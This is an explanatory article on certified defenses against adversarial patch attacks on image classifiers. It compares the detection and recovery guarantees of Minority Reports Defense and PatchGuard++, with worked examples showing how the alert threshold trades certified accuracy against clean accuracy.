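# Provable detection and provable recovery of adversarial patch attacks: certified accuracy against clean accuracy

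## Patch attacks and the two guarantees a defense can give

An image classifier takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "stop" or "speed limit 80" for a road sign. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which learn the link between pixels and labels from many labelled examples. An adversarial patch is a small region of the image that an attacker fills with pixels chosen to make the classifier return the wrong label. Tom Brown and colleagues showed in 2017 that a printed patch can fool a classifier in the physical world. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) lists dozens of physical attacks, including patches on traffic signs and clothing that hides its wearer from a person detector.

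Most earlier work on fooling classifiers studied a different attacker, who changes every pixel by an amount too small for a person to notice. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2020) calls such changes an unrealistic model of physical attacks, because someone with a sticker or some paint controls only the part of the scene it covers, but can change that part in any way.

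A defense can offer two kinds of provable guarantee against this attacker. The stronger is recovery, which means that no patch up to a stated size can change the correct answer. The weaker is detection, which means that a patch may change the answer, but the defense will then raise an alert. Defenses with either guarantee tend to give more wrong answers or needless alerts on images that nobody has attacked.

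### Models and test images

Many of these defenses are built around an ordinary classifier, called the base model, which is usually a convolutional network or a vision transformer. A convolutional network slides small filters over the image in successive layers to produce a feature map, a coarse grid in which each cell holds numbers describing one area of the image. A vision transformer cuts the image into square blocks, often 16×16 pixels, and uses attention to combine information from all the blocks.

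Four datasets supply most of the numbers:

- ImageNet has 1.3 million training images and 50,000 validation images in 1,000 classes, and researchers commonly crop them to 224×224 pixels.
- ImageNette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and much easier.
- CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 tiny images, 32×32 pixels each, in ten classes.
- GTSRB, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, has 51,839 images of road signs, which Huang, Ma and Li (2021), in *PatchCensor*, used at 48×48 pixels.

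The dataset matters a great deal when comparing results. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) reports that the same type of undefended vision transformer correctly labels 99.8% of ImageNette images but 84.8% of ImageNet images.

### What the attacker may do

Call the clean image x and the attacker's pixels x″. Let p be a grid the size of the image, with a 1 at every pixel inside the patch and a 0 everywhere else. The patched image x′ is then

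x′ = (1 − p) ⊙ x + p ⊙ x″

where ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. Where p is 0, the second term vanishes and the original pixel stays. Where p is 1, the attacker's pixel replaces it. The attacker picks x″ freely and picks p from a set of allowed regions, normally every square of a given size at every position, including squares that lie right on top of the object. A(x) stands for all the patched images that can result.

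The usual test patch on ImageNet is a square covering about 2% of the image. On a 224×224 image, that is 32×32 pixels, or 1,024 out of 50,176. The square fits in 193 × 193 = 37,249 positions. Its 1,024 pixels have three colour values each, with 256 levels per value, which gives 256 to the power of 3,072 possible patches. A computer can list the positions but not the contents, which is why many defenses blank out parts of the image. Once a mask hides the whole patch, its contents no longer matter. On CIFAR-10, the common sizes are 2×2 pixels (0.4%) and 5×5 (2.4%).

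The standard threat model also gives the attacker full knowledge of the base model's weights and of the defense, but it limits the size of the patch. The defender has to assume a maximum size, and the proof does not cover larger patches.

Chiang and colleagues point out that a proof against square patches also covers any shape that fits inside the square, because the attacker can leave some of the pixels unchanged. A strip one pixel high and 224 pixels long has far fewer pixels than a 32×32 square but does not fit inside it, so a proof against the square does not extend to the strip. Xiang and colleagues tested a defense whose proof had to cover every rectangle of up to 1% of the image, including long strips. On 500 ImageNet images, they could prove recovery for 49.8%, compared with 68.2% when the proof had to cover only a 1% square.

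### Why defenses without proofs lost trust

The early defenses relied on cues that patches tend to leave. Digital watermarking, which Jamie Hayes proposed in 2018, computes how strongly the classifier's error responds to each pixel and blanks out regions where the large values cluster. *Local Gradients Smoothing* (2018), by Muzammal Naseer and colleagues, dims pixels wherever the local contrast is high, because neighbouring pixels differ sharply inside a typical patch.

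Chiang and colleagues first tested both defenses on ImageNet against an attacker who ignored them, and roughly reproduced the published results. With a 42×42 patch, accuracy under attack was 78% for gradient smoothing and 56% for watermarking. Then they let the attacker take the defense into account. Such an attack uses gradients to find how to change each patch pixel so that the classifier's error grows, takes a small step in that direction, and repeats. For gradient smoothing, they included the smoothing step in the gradient computation. Watermarking contains a step with no usable gradient, so they computed gradients as if it left the image unchanged. Accuracy dropped to 14% for gradient smoothing and 13% for watermarking, and with 60×60 patches it was 3% and 5%. This attacker could place patches only in the corners of the image, so it was considerably weaker than the attacker described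 above.

Watermarking's second weakness was that it lowered accuracy on clean images. When there is no patch, the region that most affects the classifier is often the object itself, so the defense damages the pixels the classifier needs. *Local Gradients Smoothing* reports a resulting drop in accuracy of 22.8%.

Such tests give only an upper bound on accuracy against patch attacks, because a stronger attack may lower the figure. Certificates give a lower bound. Each is a proof, for one clean image and one stated patch size, that the guarantee holds for every image in A(x), however much the attacker knew about the defense.

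It may help to see how anyone can prove such a thing without trying every patch. Chiang and colleagues gave the first certificate against patches, with a method called interval bound propagation:

1. Fix one position of the patch. Let each pixel inside it range over all values from 0 to 1, and hold the rest of the image constant.
2. Compute, layer by layer, the lowest and highest value that each number in the network could take.
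3. Compare the final scores. If the lowest possible score of the true label is at least as high as the highest possible score of every other label, no patch at that position can make another label win.
4. Repeat for every position.

The ranges widen from layer to layer, so the method works only if the network is specially trained to keep them narrow, and that training lowers accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with 5×5 patches, the best network had certificates for 30.3% of test images and labelled 47.8% of clean images correctly. The same architecture reaches about 89% on clean images, presumably with ordinary training. The team did not expect the method to scale to ImageNet.

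Certificates have two general limits. First, a missing certificate means only that the proof attempt failed; a successful attack may not exist. Second, the usual certificates start from a clean image, and checking correctness requires the true label, so developers compute them on test sets before deployment. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) stresses that this leaves open what anyone can prove about an incoming image that may already carry a patch.

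### Detection and recovery

Suppose an attacker puts a sticker on a stop sign that makes the base model classify it as "speed limit 80". The sticker is within the stated size, and the clean photograph of the sign had a certificate. Depending on the kind of certificate, the defense may respond as follows.

| Response to the patched sign | Recovery certificate | Detection certificate |
|---|---|---|
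| "stop", no alert | allowed | allowed |
| alert | ruled out | allowed |
| "speed limit 80", no alert | ruled out | ruled out |

Let D be the defended model and y the true label. A recovery certificate for x guarantees that D(x′) = y for every x′ in A(x). A detection certificate guarantees that for every x′ in A(x), either D(x′) = y or D(x′) is an alert. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines certified detection this way. Some other papers require an alert whenever the patch changes the model's answer, right or wrong.

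The name "detection" is slightly misleading, because the defense doesn't have to notice every patch. If the sticker has no effect and the answer is still "stop", the defense doesn't have to raise an alert. The table also shows that recovery is the stronger guarantee, since any response that satisfies it also satisfies detection.

*Minority Reports Defense* (2020), by Michael McCoyd and colleagues, was an early certified detector. It covers each candidate patch location in turn and checks how the predictions change. In *PatchGuard++* (2021), Xiang and Mittal gave two reasons for aiming for detection instead of recovery.

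One reason was that recovery defenses were still weak. Against a 2% patch on ImageNet, the best one in Xiang and Mittal's comparison certified 26.0% of images and labelled 54.6% of clean images correctly, while good undefended models labelled 80% or more correctly. By asking only for detection, Xiang and Mittal raised the certified share to 39.0% and clean accuracy to 60.9%. The other reason was that an alert is a tolerable outcome for some systems, such as a car that can warn the driver and hand back control. Huang and colleagues make the same case for driving assistance and add that the car could also make a cautious manoeuvre.

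The argument from the numbers soon weakened. Later in 2021, Xiang and colleagues reported recovery certificates for 62.1% of ImageNet images against a patch covering 2% of the image, with 83.9% of clean images labelled correctly. The hand-over argument does not depend on any benchmark, but it requires someone who can take over. Xiang and colleagues object that a fully driverless car has no such person, and that an attacker who can force an alert every time still stops the system from working. This objection seems right for driverless cars, but it is much weaker at, say, a staffed checkpoint, where an alert sends a bag to a human inspector.

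### Counting on ten images

A defense that raises an alert on every image satisfies the definition of detection but is useless. A detection certificate therefore means little without a measure of how the defense handles clean images, and there are several such measures.

In a hypothetical example, a detection defense with two settings checks ten clean test images. It raises alerts on weaker evidence under the strict setting than under the lenient one.

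| Image | Base model's label | Lenient: alert? | Lenient: certificate? | Strict: alert? | Strict: certificate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | correct | no | yes | no | yes |
| 7 | correct | no | no | no | yes |
| 8 | correct | no | no | yes | no |
| 9 | correct | yes | no | yes | no |
| 10 | wrong | no | no | no | no |

Images 7 and 8 are the ones to watch. Under the lenient setting, some patched version of image 7 could slip through with a wrong label. The strict setting catches all of those versions, so image 7 gains a certificate. But image 8 happens to show the same weak signs of trouble with no patch on it at all, and the strict setting raises an alert there for nothing. The counts come out like this:

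| Measure | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, ignoring alerts | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Alert-free clean accuracy | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| False alert ratio | 1 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| Certified accuracy for detection | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Clean accuracy is the share of unpatched images that get the correct label. If one ignores alerts, it depends only on the base model, so false alerts cannot lower it. Alert-free clean accuracy counts only images that get the correct label and raise no alert, so each false alert lowers the count by one. The false alert ratio is the share that raise an alert among the nine images the base model gets right. An alert on image 10, which the base model gets wrong, would probably be useful to an operator but would change none of these numbers.

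Certified accuracy is the share of images that have both a correct label and a certificate. For detection, it is 60% under the lenient setting and 70% under the strict one. The strict setting certifies one more image but causes the false alert on image 8.

A recovery defense around the same base model never raises an alert, so only two of these numbers apply to it. If it labels images 1 to 9 correctly and has recovery certificates for images 1 to 4, its clean accuracy is 90% and its certified accuracy for recovery is 40%. That 40% is not directly comparable to the 60% or 70% for detection, because the detection defense may respond to any attack on its certified images with an alert instead of the correct label.

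Some published figures for clean accuracy count alerts on clean images as errors and others ignore them, and the difference can be large. Xiang and Mittal list four settings of their defense on CIFAR-10, with clean accuracy falling from 84.8% to 78.0% as alerts become easier to trigger. All four settings use the same base model, so these figures must count alerts as errors. Huang and colleagues state that their own clean accuracy ignores alerts, and they list Xiang and Mittal's defense at 91.32% for all four settings, apparently for that reason. If both sets of figures are for the same base model, about one in seven of the clean images it labels correctly raises an alert at the strictest setting.

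## Sliding a mask over the image and reading the grid of predictions

A defender who knew where the patch was could paint a grey square over it and classify the rest of the image. Because the defender doesn't know the location, *Minority Reports Defense* covers every possible location in turn and checks how the classifier's answers, called masked predictions, are arranged. Zhou and colleagues wrote in 2025 that almost all effective certified detectors rely on masks.

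### The prediction grid

McCoyd's team first measured how large a patch an attacker needs on MNIST, a set of 28×28-pixel images of handwritten digits. For each image, they picked a wrong label that the classifier rated very unlikely and optimized a separate patch at every position to force that label. The attack worked on 19% of 100 images with 4×4 patches, 45% with 6×6 and 80% with 8×8. When 6×6 patches could force the label on an image, they could do so from 41 positions on average. The attack seems much easier when any wrong label will do. Chiang and colleagues cut the accuracy of a different undefended MNIST network to 3.3% with 5×5 patches, and McCoyd's team adopted that patch size for its defense.

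One defense for MNIST against a 5×5 patch slides a 7×7 mask over each 28×28 image, one pixel at a time. The mask fits in 28 − 7 + 1 = 22 positions along each side, so there are 22 × 22 = 484 masked versions of the image. The classifier labels each version and gives a confidence score for every digit. The prediction grid consists of these 484 results, arranged by mask position.

The mask is two pixels wider than the patch so that several masks hide the patch completely. Suppose the patch fills pixel rows 10 to 14. A mask that starts at row 8, 9 or 10 covers all five rows, but one that starts at row 7 misses row 14, and one that starts at row 11 misses row 10. The same is true of columns, so 3 × 3 = 9 masks hide the whole patch, and their predictions form a 3×3 block in the grid. The attacker has no influence on these nine predictions. They are the "minority reports" of the title, because most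 of the other predictions may be wrong.

The paper does not discuss what happens at the border of the image. A 22×22 grid implies that the masks stay inside the image, so just one mask hides a patch in the corner. A patch has the full block of nine masks only if it is at least two pixels from every edge, which is true of 400 of the 576 possible positions. Letting the mask hang over the edge by up to two pixels would give every position its nine masks and would take 26 × 26 = 676 predictions.

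### Votes and alerts

On a clean image, nearly all cells of the prediction grid usually show the same label, with a few scattered errors where the mask hides an important stroke. On a patched image, one expects a small cluster of cells with the true label, surrounded by cells with the attacker's label. Xiang and Mittal later described this kind of step as extracting "a pattern from all masked predictions". The simplest version of the defense looks for the pattern as follows:

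1. Look at every 3×3 block of cells in the prediction grid. A 22×22 grid contains 20 × 20 = 400 such blocks, which overlap.
2. If all nine cells of a block show the same label, write that label into the matching cell of a second, 20×20 grid, called the voting grid. Otherwise leave that cell empty.
3. If only one label appears in the voting grid, return it. If two or more labels appear, raise an alert.

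Here is a 6×6 piece of a prediction grid for a hypothetical image of a "1". The patch makes the classifier answer "2" unless the mask hides it completely. The resulting piece of the voting grid is on the right, with dots for empty cells.

```
Prediction grid      Voting grid

1 1 1 2 2 2          1 . . 2
1 1 1 2 2 2          . . . 2
1 1 1 2 2 2          . . . 2
2 2 2 2 2 2          2 2 2 2
2 2 2 2 2 2
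2 2 2 2 2 2
```

Only one vote for "1" remains, but together with the votes for "2" it is enough to trigger an alert. Real attacks tend to leave more evidence. In one of the paper's MNIST examples, a ring of cells around the protected block also shows the true label, presumably because the patch stops working when the mask hides part of it. Another example has votes for three labels. These patches were designed to fool only the classifier, though, and an attacker who knew about the defense might leave less evidence.

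The rule requires nine matching cells so that scattered errors, which sometimes occur on clean images, cannot produce a vote. But neighbouring masks hide mostly the same pixels, so errors also come in clusters, and a large enough cluster causes a false alert. The paper shows a clean digit for which most masks give "3" but a cluster in the upper left gives "5". A "5" with a patch in the upper left could produce the same grid, with the attacker's label, "3", everywhere else. The simple rule raises an alert because it cannot distinguish the two cases from the grid alone.

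The full defense replaces unanimity with a rule based on confidence. For each block and each label c, it takes the nine confidence scores for c, drops the lowest, and averages the other eight:

- If the average is at least τ, the block votes for c.
- If no label reaches τ, the cell in the voting grid stays empty.

Suppose eight cells of a block predict "3" with a confidence of 0.97, while the ninth predicts a different label and gives "3" only 0.20. Under the simple rule, the block casts no vote. The new rule drops the lowest score, so the average is 0.97 and the block votes for "3" at a threshold of τ = 0.9. Averaging all nine scores would give 0.88, which is below the threshold. The new rule can also remove votes. If all nine cells predict "5" with a confidence of 0.6, the block votes under the simple rule but not under the new rule with τ = 0.9. At that threshold, the false alert on the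 clean digit disappears.

### The proof, and how one empty cell breaks it

The certificate requires that every cell of the clean image's voting grid contains a vote for the true label y, with no empty cells. For such an image, the defense will either return y or raise an alert, whatever patch the attacker adds. The proof assumes that nine masks hide every possible patch, so masks must be able to hang over the border:

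1. Let p mark the patch region, as before, and let m be one of the nine masks that hide it, with a 1 at every covered pixel. Outside m, the patched image x′ has the same pixels as the clean image x, so (1 − m) ⊙ x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x.
2. The classifier therefore receives the same input in both cases and gives the same confidence scores. This is true for all nine masks, so the vote that depends on them is still y.
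3. Assume the worst about all other predictions, namely that the attacker can set them at will. If any other label gets a vote, the voting grid contains two labels and the defense raises an alert. If no other label gets a vote, the defense returns y.

The proof assumes only that the classifier always gives the same output for the same input. It uses no information about the classifier's layers or weights, whereas interval bound propagation has to follow ranges of values through every layer. The proof also works for both voting rules, since each vote depends only on the nine predictions in its block.

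A developer can check part of the condition without knowing the true label. If the voting grid is full and contains a single label, no patch can change that label unnoticed, even if the label is wrong. McCoyd and colleagues call such an image "certified safe". If the label is also correct, they call the image "certified accurate", and only these images count towards certified accuracy.

Suppose that a clean image of a "3" produces votes for "3" in 399 of the 400 cells and leaves one cell empty. The attacker places the patch where all nine masks belonging to the empty cell hide it. Those nine predictions don't change, so the cell stays empty. Every other block contains at least one prediction from a mask that leaves part of the patch visible, which we have to assume the attacker controls. If the attacker turns all such predictions into "8", the blocks that overlap the protected one become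 mixed and cast no vote, and the rest vote for "8". No vote for "3" is left, so the defense returns "8" without an alert, and the image can't be certified.

Few real patches would give an attacker that much control. McCoyd and colleagues suspect that many images without a certificate are in fact safe, which seems plausible given the ring of correct predictions around the patch in their MNIST example. Still, empty cells are real weak spots. The clean digit that no longer causes a false alert at τ = 0.9 now has an empty area in its voting grid, and they note that a patch there would go undetected. They expect the defense to catch a patch in the lower right, where the votes are intact.

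### What certificates cost in clean accuracy

A high threshold τ leaves many cells empty. Weak clusters of errors then don't count as votes, so there are few false alerts, but many images can't be certified because of the empty cells. When τ is low, most cells are full, so more images are either certified or trigger an alert.

McCoyd and colleagues measured both effects for 5×5 patches on CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format as MNIST. They report alert-free clean accuracy, which counts an alert on a clean image as an error, and certified accuracy for detection. The last column gives the share of images that get the correct label and no alert but have no certificate.

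| Dataset | τ | Alert-free clean accuracy | Certified accuracy (detection) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | high | 92.4% | 43.8% | 48.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | middle | 90.6% | 62.1% | 28.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | low | 78.8% | 77.6% | 1.2 |
| Fashion MNIST | high | 93.9% | 42.0% | 51.9 |
| Fashion MNIST | middle | 93.0% | 69.4% | 23.6 |
| Fashion MNIST | low | 85.4% | 84.3% | 1.1 |
| MNIST | high | 99.4% | 64.2% | 35.2 |
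| MNIST | middle | 99.0% | 75.8% | 23.2 |
| MNIST | low | 95.1% | 94.9% | 0.2 |

On CIFAR-10, moving from the high to the middle setting lowers clean accuracy by 1.8 points and raises certified accuracy by 18.3, a gain of about ten points for each point lost. Moving from the middle to the low setting lowers clean accuracy by 11.8 points and raises certified accuracy by 15.5, a gain of only 1.3 points for each point lost. The other datasets show the same pattern. On Fashion MNIST, the first step loses 0.9 points of clean accuracy and gains 27.4 points of certified accuracy, while the second loses 7.6 and gains 14.9. On MNIST, the first step loses 0.4 and gains 11.6, while the second loses 3.9 and gains 19.1. The ratios for the first step are rough because the loss in clean accuracy is small and results varied between training runs. Over four runs on CIFAR-10, the standard deviation was 0.2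 to 0.8 points for clean accuracy and 0.5 to 1.1 for certified accuracy.

The two accuracies almost meet at the low setting because few cells in the voting grid are empty when τ is low. When a clean image's grid has no empty cells, the image is certified if every cell holds the correct label. If the cells hold different labels, the defense raises an alert and the image counts as an error. An image can therefore be correct and alert-free without a certificate only if some cells are empty. Certified accuracy can never exceed alert-free clean accuracy, so lowering τ further could add at most 1.2 points to certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 unless clean accuracy also rose.

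The classifier labels 92.5% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly when nothing is covered. At the low setting, the defense loses 13.7 points, or about one in seven of the images that the classifier gets right, presumably almost all of them to false alerts. At the high setting it loses 0.1 points. *Background and Occlusion Defenses Against Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Patches*, a Berkeley dissertation, presents the same defense and gives a false-positive rate of 0.2% for the high setting. It also notes that the network design reached 94.0% in earlier work. Measured against that figure, the loss is 1.6 points, but most of the difference comes from how the team trained the network rather than from the masks.

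### Comparison with interval bound propagation

The only earlier certificates in the paper's comparison came from Chiang and colleagues, who used interval bound propagation. Their method reached 47.8% clean and 30.3% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, and Minority Reports beats both figures at all three settings. On MNIST, their method reached 92.9% clean and 62.0% certified accuracy, against 99.4% and 64.2% for Minority Reports at the high setting.

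The certified figures are not directly comparable, because Chiang and colleagues proved recovery and McCoyd's team proved only detection. Some of the gain in certified accuracy probably comes from the weaker guarantee, but the published figures don't show how much. The gain in clean accuracy is more convincing, because the figures for Minority Reports already count alerts as errors, and interval bound propagation never raises any. This gain is also plausible because interval bound propagation needs a network trained to keep its ranges narrow, while Minority Reports needs one that can classify images partly covered by a grey square.

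### Training on covered images

The votes and the certificates both depend on correct predictions on masked images, but a classifier trained only on complete images may fail when part of the image is missing. McCoyd's team therefore covered a randomly placed square in every training image. They also gave the network a second input marking the covered pixels, which modified convolutions used to handle the gaps. When nothing is covered, these convolutions work like ordinary ones.

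This training had almost no effect on accuracy on complete images. Accuracy stayed at 92.5% on CIFAR-10, fell from 94.1% to 93.8% on Fashion MNIST, and rose from 99.58% to 99.63% on MNIST, all within the variation between runs. Without the training, the team found the defense "extremely ineffective", though they give no figures. The proof is valid for any classifier, but hardly any image would meet its condition with a poorly suited one.

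### One model run per mask

The main practical drawback is that the defense has to run the whole classifier once per mask on every incoming image. With masks inside the image, that means 484 runs on MNIST and 676 on CIFAR-10. Interval bound propagation also checks every patch position, but only to compute certificates. Its network needs only one run to classify an image.

On larger images, moving the mask one pixel at a time takes an impractical number of model runs. For a 32×32 patch on a 224×224 image, a 34×34 mask has 191 × 191 = 36,481 positions. McCoyd and colleagues suggest moving the mask in steps of s pixels. The mask then needs a side of p + 3s to guarantee that at least nine positions fully cover a patch of side p. Two extra steps would be enough if the patch lined up with the mask positions, and the third allows for patches that don't. With s = 8, the mask for the 32×32 patch is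 56×56 pixels and the number of runs falls to 484, the same as on MNIST. With s = 16, it falls to 100, but the mask is 80×80 pixels and hides 13% of the image instead of 6%, which makes it harder for the model to classify the masked images correctly.

The method can handle other patch shapes if the defender knows the shape in advance. A w×h rectangle needs a (w + 2)×(h + 2) mask when the step is one pixel. For any other shape, the mask is the area the shape sweeps out when shifted by up to one pixel in each direction.

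According to Xiang and Mittal, Minority Reports needs 100 times as much computation on CIFAR-10 as their own PatchGuard++, which masks the feature map so that the computationally heavy layers run only once per image. They also called Minority Reports computationally infeasible on ImageNet, which seems too strong if the mask can move in larger steps.

Much of the computation comes from hiding every patch nine times. A proof of detection requires only a covering mask set, in which every allowed patch position lies wholly inside at least one mask. On MNIST, a 7×7 mask moved three pixels at a time covers every 5×5 patch with 8 × 8 = 64 masks instead of 484. Some later detectors use such a set and, in the form Zhou and colleagues describe, raise an alert if any masked prediction differs from the prediction on the full image. One wrong masked prediction on a clean image then causes a false alert,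 which the 3×3 blocks were meant to prevent.

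## Masking the feature map instead of the image

*Minority Reports Defense* reruns the whole network for every mask. PatchGuard++, by Xiang and Mittal, does most of the computation only once, to produce the feature map, and then slides the mask over the map's cells. The defender needs to know how many cells a patch can influence to be sure that some mask covers all of them.

### Small receptive fields

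The receptive field of a cell is the part of the image that can influence it. A filter of width 3 combines three neighbouring pixels. If a second filter of width 3 combines three neighbouring outputs of the first, its result depends on five pixels, and each further such layer widens the field. In ResNet-50, a standard network with 50 layers, the field measures 483×483 pixels. It extends 241 pixels from its centre in every direction, so on a 224×224 image every pixel can influence every cell. A mask guaranteed to hide all effects of a patch would therefore have to cover the whole feature map.

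In practice, a cell responds mostly to pixels near the centre of its field. *PatchGuard* (2020), which introduced the recovery defense that PatchGuard++ builds on, measured how far the damage from a patch spreads in ResNet-50. It computed a separate label from each cell and attacked ImageNet images with patches covering 3% of the image. The share of cells with a wrong label rose from 59.9% to 84.4%, and the final label was wrong for 99.9% of the images. On ImageNette, the share of wrong cells rose from 15.3% to 56.4%. A patch therefore doesn't corrupt every cell, but nobody can say in advance which cells will escape, and a proof needs a limit on the damage that holds for every patch.

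BagNet limits the receptive field of each cell in the feature map. Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge designed it in 2019 to make a classifier's decisions easier to interpret. It has the structure of ResNet-50 but replaces many of the 3×3 filters with 1×1 filters, which don't combine neighbouring positions, so the field stays small. In BagNet-33, the version that PatchGuard++ uses, the field is 33×33 pixels. A patch that doesn't overlap a cell's field can't change that cell, whatever pixels the patch contains.

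### How large the mask must be

Counting along one row of the image gives the size of the mask. Let p be the patch width, r the receptive field width, and s the stride, the distance in pixels between the receptive fields of neighbouring cells.

1. Suppose the patch covers pixels a to a + p − 1, and the field of some cell covers pixels t to t + r − 1.
2. The two overlap if the field starts no later than the patch ends (t ≤ a + p − 1) and ends no earlier than the patch starts (t ≥ a − r + 1).
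3. That leaves p + r − 1 pixels at which an overlapping field can start.
4. Fields start only every s pixels, so at most (p + r − 1)/s of them, rounded up, start in that range.

The mask therefore needs a width of

w = ⌈(p + r − 1)/s⌉

cells, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The same count applies to columns, so a patch can change at most a block of w × w cells. The PatchGuard paper gives a stride of 8 for BagNet. For a 32×32 patch and BagNet-33, w = (32 + 33 − 1)/8 = 8, so the patch can change at most 64 cells.

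The paper also gives the feature map of BagNet-17, which has 17×17 receptive fields, as 26×26 cells for a 224×224 image. This matches fields that start every eight pixels and stay inside the image. By the same arithmetic, BagNet-33 has 24×24 = 576 cells. An 8×8 window fits in 24 − 8 + 1 = 17 positions along each side, or 289 in all. A patch near the border changes fewer cells, and some window inside the map still covers all of them, so the 289 windows are a covering mask set.

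Each window hides 11% of the feature map, although the patch covers only 2% of the image. With BagNet-17, w falls to 6 and the window hides only 5% of the map. BagNet performs badly on tiny images, so Xiang and Mittal enlarged the CIFAR-10 images from 32×32 to 192×192 pixels, which turns a 5×5 patch into a 30×30 one. The formula again gives w = 8, but the map should have only 20×20 cells, so the window would hide 16% of it.

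### How PatchGuard++ works

BagNet computes one score per label from each cell and averages the scores over all cells. A small receptive field is not enough to protect this average. A patch can push the scores of 64 cells so high that they outweigh the other 512, and the PatchGuard team did find abnormally large scores in attacked images. PatchGuard++ therefore checks what happens when it leaves out each possible block:

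1. Compute the feature map and the full prediction, which is the label with nothing masked.
2. For each window, blank out the cells inside it and compute the masked prediction and its confidence.
3. If the confidence is below τ, ignore this prediction. Such an abstention cannot cause an alert.
4. If the confidence is above τ and the label differs from the full prediction, raise an alert.
5. If no window has caused an alert, return the full prediction.

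A single confident disagreement is enough for an alert, whereas Minority Reports needs a whole 3×3 block of predictions to cast a dissenting vote.

For each window, PatchGuard++ repeats only the averaging, which a program can do by subtracting the window's scores from the total. This explains the 100-fold saving over Minority Reports on CIFAR-10. On a Tesla P100 graphics card, PatchGuard reports 12.1 milliseconds per image for BagNet-17 alone and 16.6 milliseconds with its recovery rule, which also slides a window over the feature map. Using small filters is also faster than cutting the image into overlapping strips and classifying each strip separately, which is another way to get small receptive fields. PatchGuard's version of the strip method took 387.9 milliseconds.

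### The certificate

A clean image with true label y has a detection certificate if every masked prediction is y with a confidence above τ. The proof is short:

1. The patch changes cells only inside one w × w block, and at least one window covers this block.
2. With that window blanked out, the patched image and the clean image have the same remaining cells. The masked prediction is therefore still y, with the same confidence above τ.
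3. If the full prediction on the patched image is also y, the defense either returns y or raises an alert. If the full prediction is any other label, it conflicts with the confident prediction from step 2, and the defense raises an alert.

The condition also implies that the unmasked prediction on the clean image is correct. Nine 8×8 windows tile the 24×24 map, so each cell is missing from exactly one of the nine masked totals, and for each class these totals add up to eight times the full total. If y has the highest score in all nine, it also has the highest score overall. A certified image therefore gets the correct label and no alert when there is no patch, so certified accuracy cannot exceed alert-free clean accuracy.

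### Two stop signs

A hypothetical feature map has one row of six cells, and a window three cells wide fits over it in four positions. The classifier has two labels, "stop" and "speed limit 80". Each cell contributes a number, positive for "stop" and negative for "speed limit 80". The sign of the sum t determines the label, and the confidence is 1/(1 + e^−|t|). The threshold τ is 0.7.

One photograph shows a large stop sign, and each of its six cells contributes 1. The other shows a small stop sign in the middle, and its cells contribute 0.1, 2, 2, 2, 0.1 and 0.1. In both, the attacker's patch sets cells 2, 3 and 4 to −5 each.

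| Masked cells | Large sign, clean | Large sign, patched | Small sign, clean | Small sign, patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | stop, 1.00 | limit, 1.00 | stop, 1.00 | limit, 1.00 |
| 1 to 3 | stop, 0.95 | limit, 0.95 | stop, 0.90 | limit, 0.99 |
| 2 to 4 | stop, 0.95 | stop, 0.95 | stop, 0.57 | stop, 0.57 |
| 3 to 5 | stop, 0.95 | limit, 0.95 | stop, 0.90 | limit, 0.99 |
| 4 to 6 | stop, 0.95 | limit, 1.00 | stop, 0.98 | limit, 1.00 |
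| Response | "stop" | alert | "stop" | "speed limit 80" |

The clean photograph of the large sign has a certificate, because all four masked predictions are "stop" with a confidence of 0.95. The patch changes the full prediction to "speed limit 80", but it cannot change the prediction with cells 2 to 4 masked. That prediction is still "stop" at 0.95, so the defense raises an alert.

The small sign has no certificate because masking cells 2 to 4 removes nearly all of it and lowers the confidence in "stop" to 0.57. If the attacker puts the patch in those cells, the one prediction that the patch cannot influence is an abstention, and all the others agree on "speed limit 80". The defense then returns that label without an alert.

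At τ = 0.5, the small sign would have a certificate and the same attack would cause an alert. But a lower threshold also lets low-confidence mistakes on clean images cause false alerts. If masking the middle of another clean sign gave "speed limit 80" with a confidence of 0.57, it would cause no alert at τ = 0.7 but a false alert at τ = 0.5.

### The original results

Xiang and Mittal tested PatchGuard++ against patches covering 2% of the image on ImageNet and ImageNette, and 2.4% on CIFAR-10. In the table, alerts count as errors in clean accuracy, and certified accuracy is for detection.

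| τ | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, certified | ImageNette, clean | ImageNette, certified | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 62.9% | 28.0% | 96.9% | 87.7% | 84.8% | 68.9% |
| 0.7 | 62.7% | 32.0% | 96.6% | 90.2% | 82.5% | 71.7% |
| 0.6 | 62.1% | 35.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% | 80.2% | 74.3% |
| 0.5 | 60.9% | 39.0% | 95.3% | 92.9% | 78.0% | 76.3% |
| 0.3 | 56.1% | 45.4% | not given | not given | not given | not given |

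(The paper's introduction gives 92.2% instead of 92.9% for ImageNette.)

These numbers are now mostly of historical interest, since later work has run the same alert rule on much stronger base models, but they still illustrate the threshold's effect. On ImageNet, lowering τ from 0.8 to 0.5 reduces clean accuracy by 2.0 points and raises certified accuracy by 11.0 points. Lowering it further to 0.3 reduces clean accuracy by another 4.8 points and raises certified accuracy by only 6.4. Minority Reports had the same diminishing returns.

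Huang and colleagues list the clean accuracy of PatchGuard++ on ImageNet without alerts as 62.96%, so alerts barely reduce it at τ = 0.8. At τ = 0.5, false alerts occur on about 3% of the images that the base model labels correctly, and at τ = 0.3, on about 11%.

The main problem on ImageNet was abstention. If a clean image gets the correct label and no alert but has no certificate, at least one of its masked predictions must be an abstention, as with the small stop sign. Such images made up 34.9% of all ImageNet images at τ = 0.8 and 21.9% at τ = 0.5, compared with 2.4% on ImageNette at τ = 0.5. A likely reason is that many of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are similar, such as its many breeds of dog. A classifier that splits its confidence among three breeds may well choose the right one with a confidence below 0.5.

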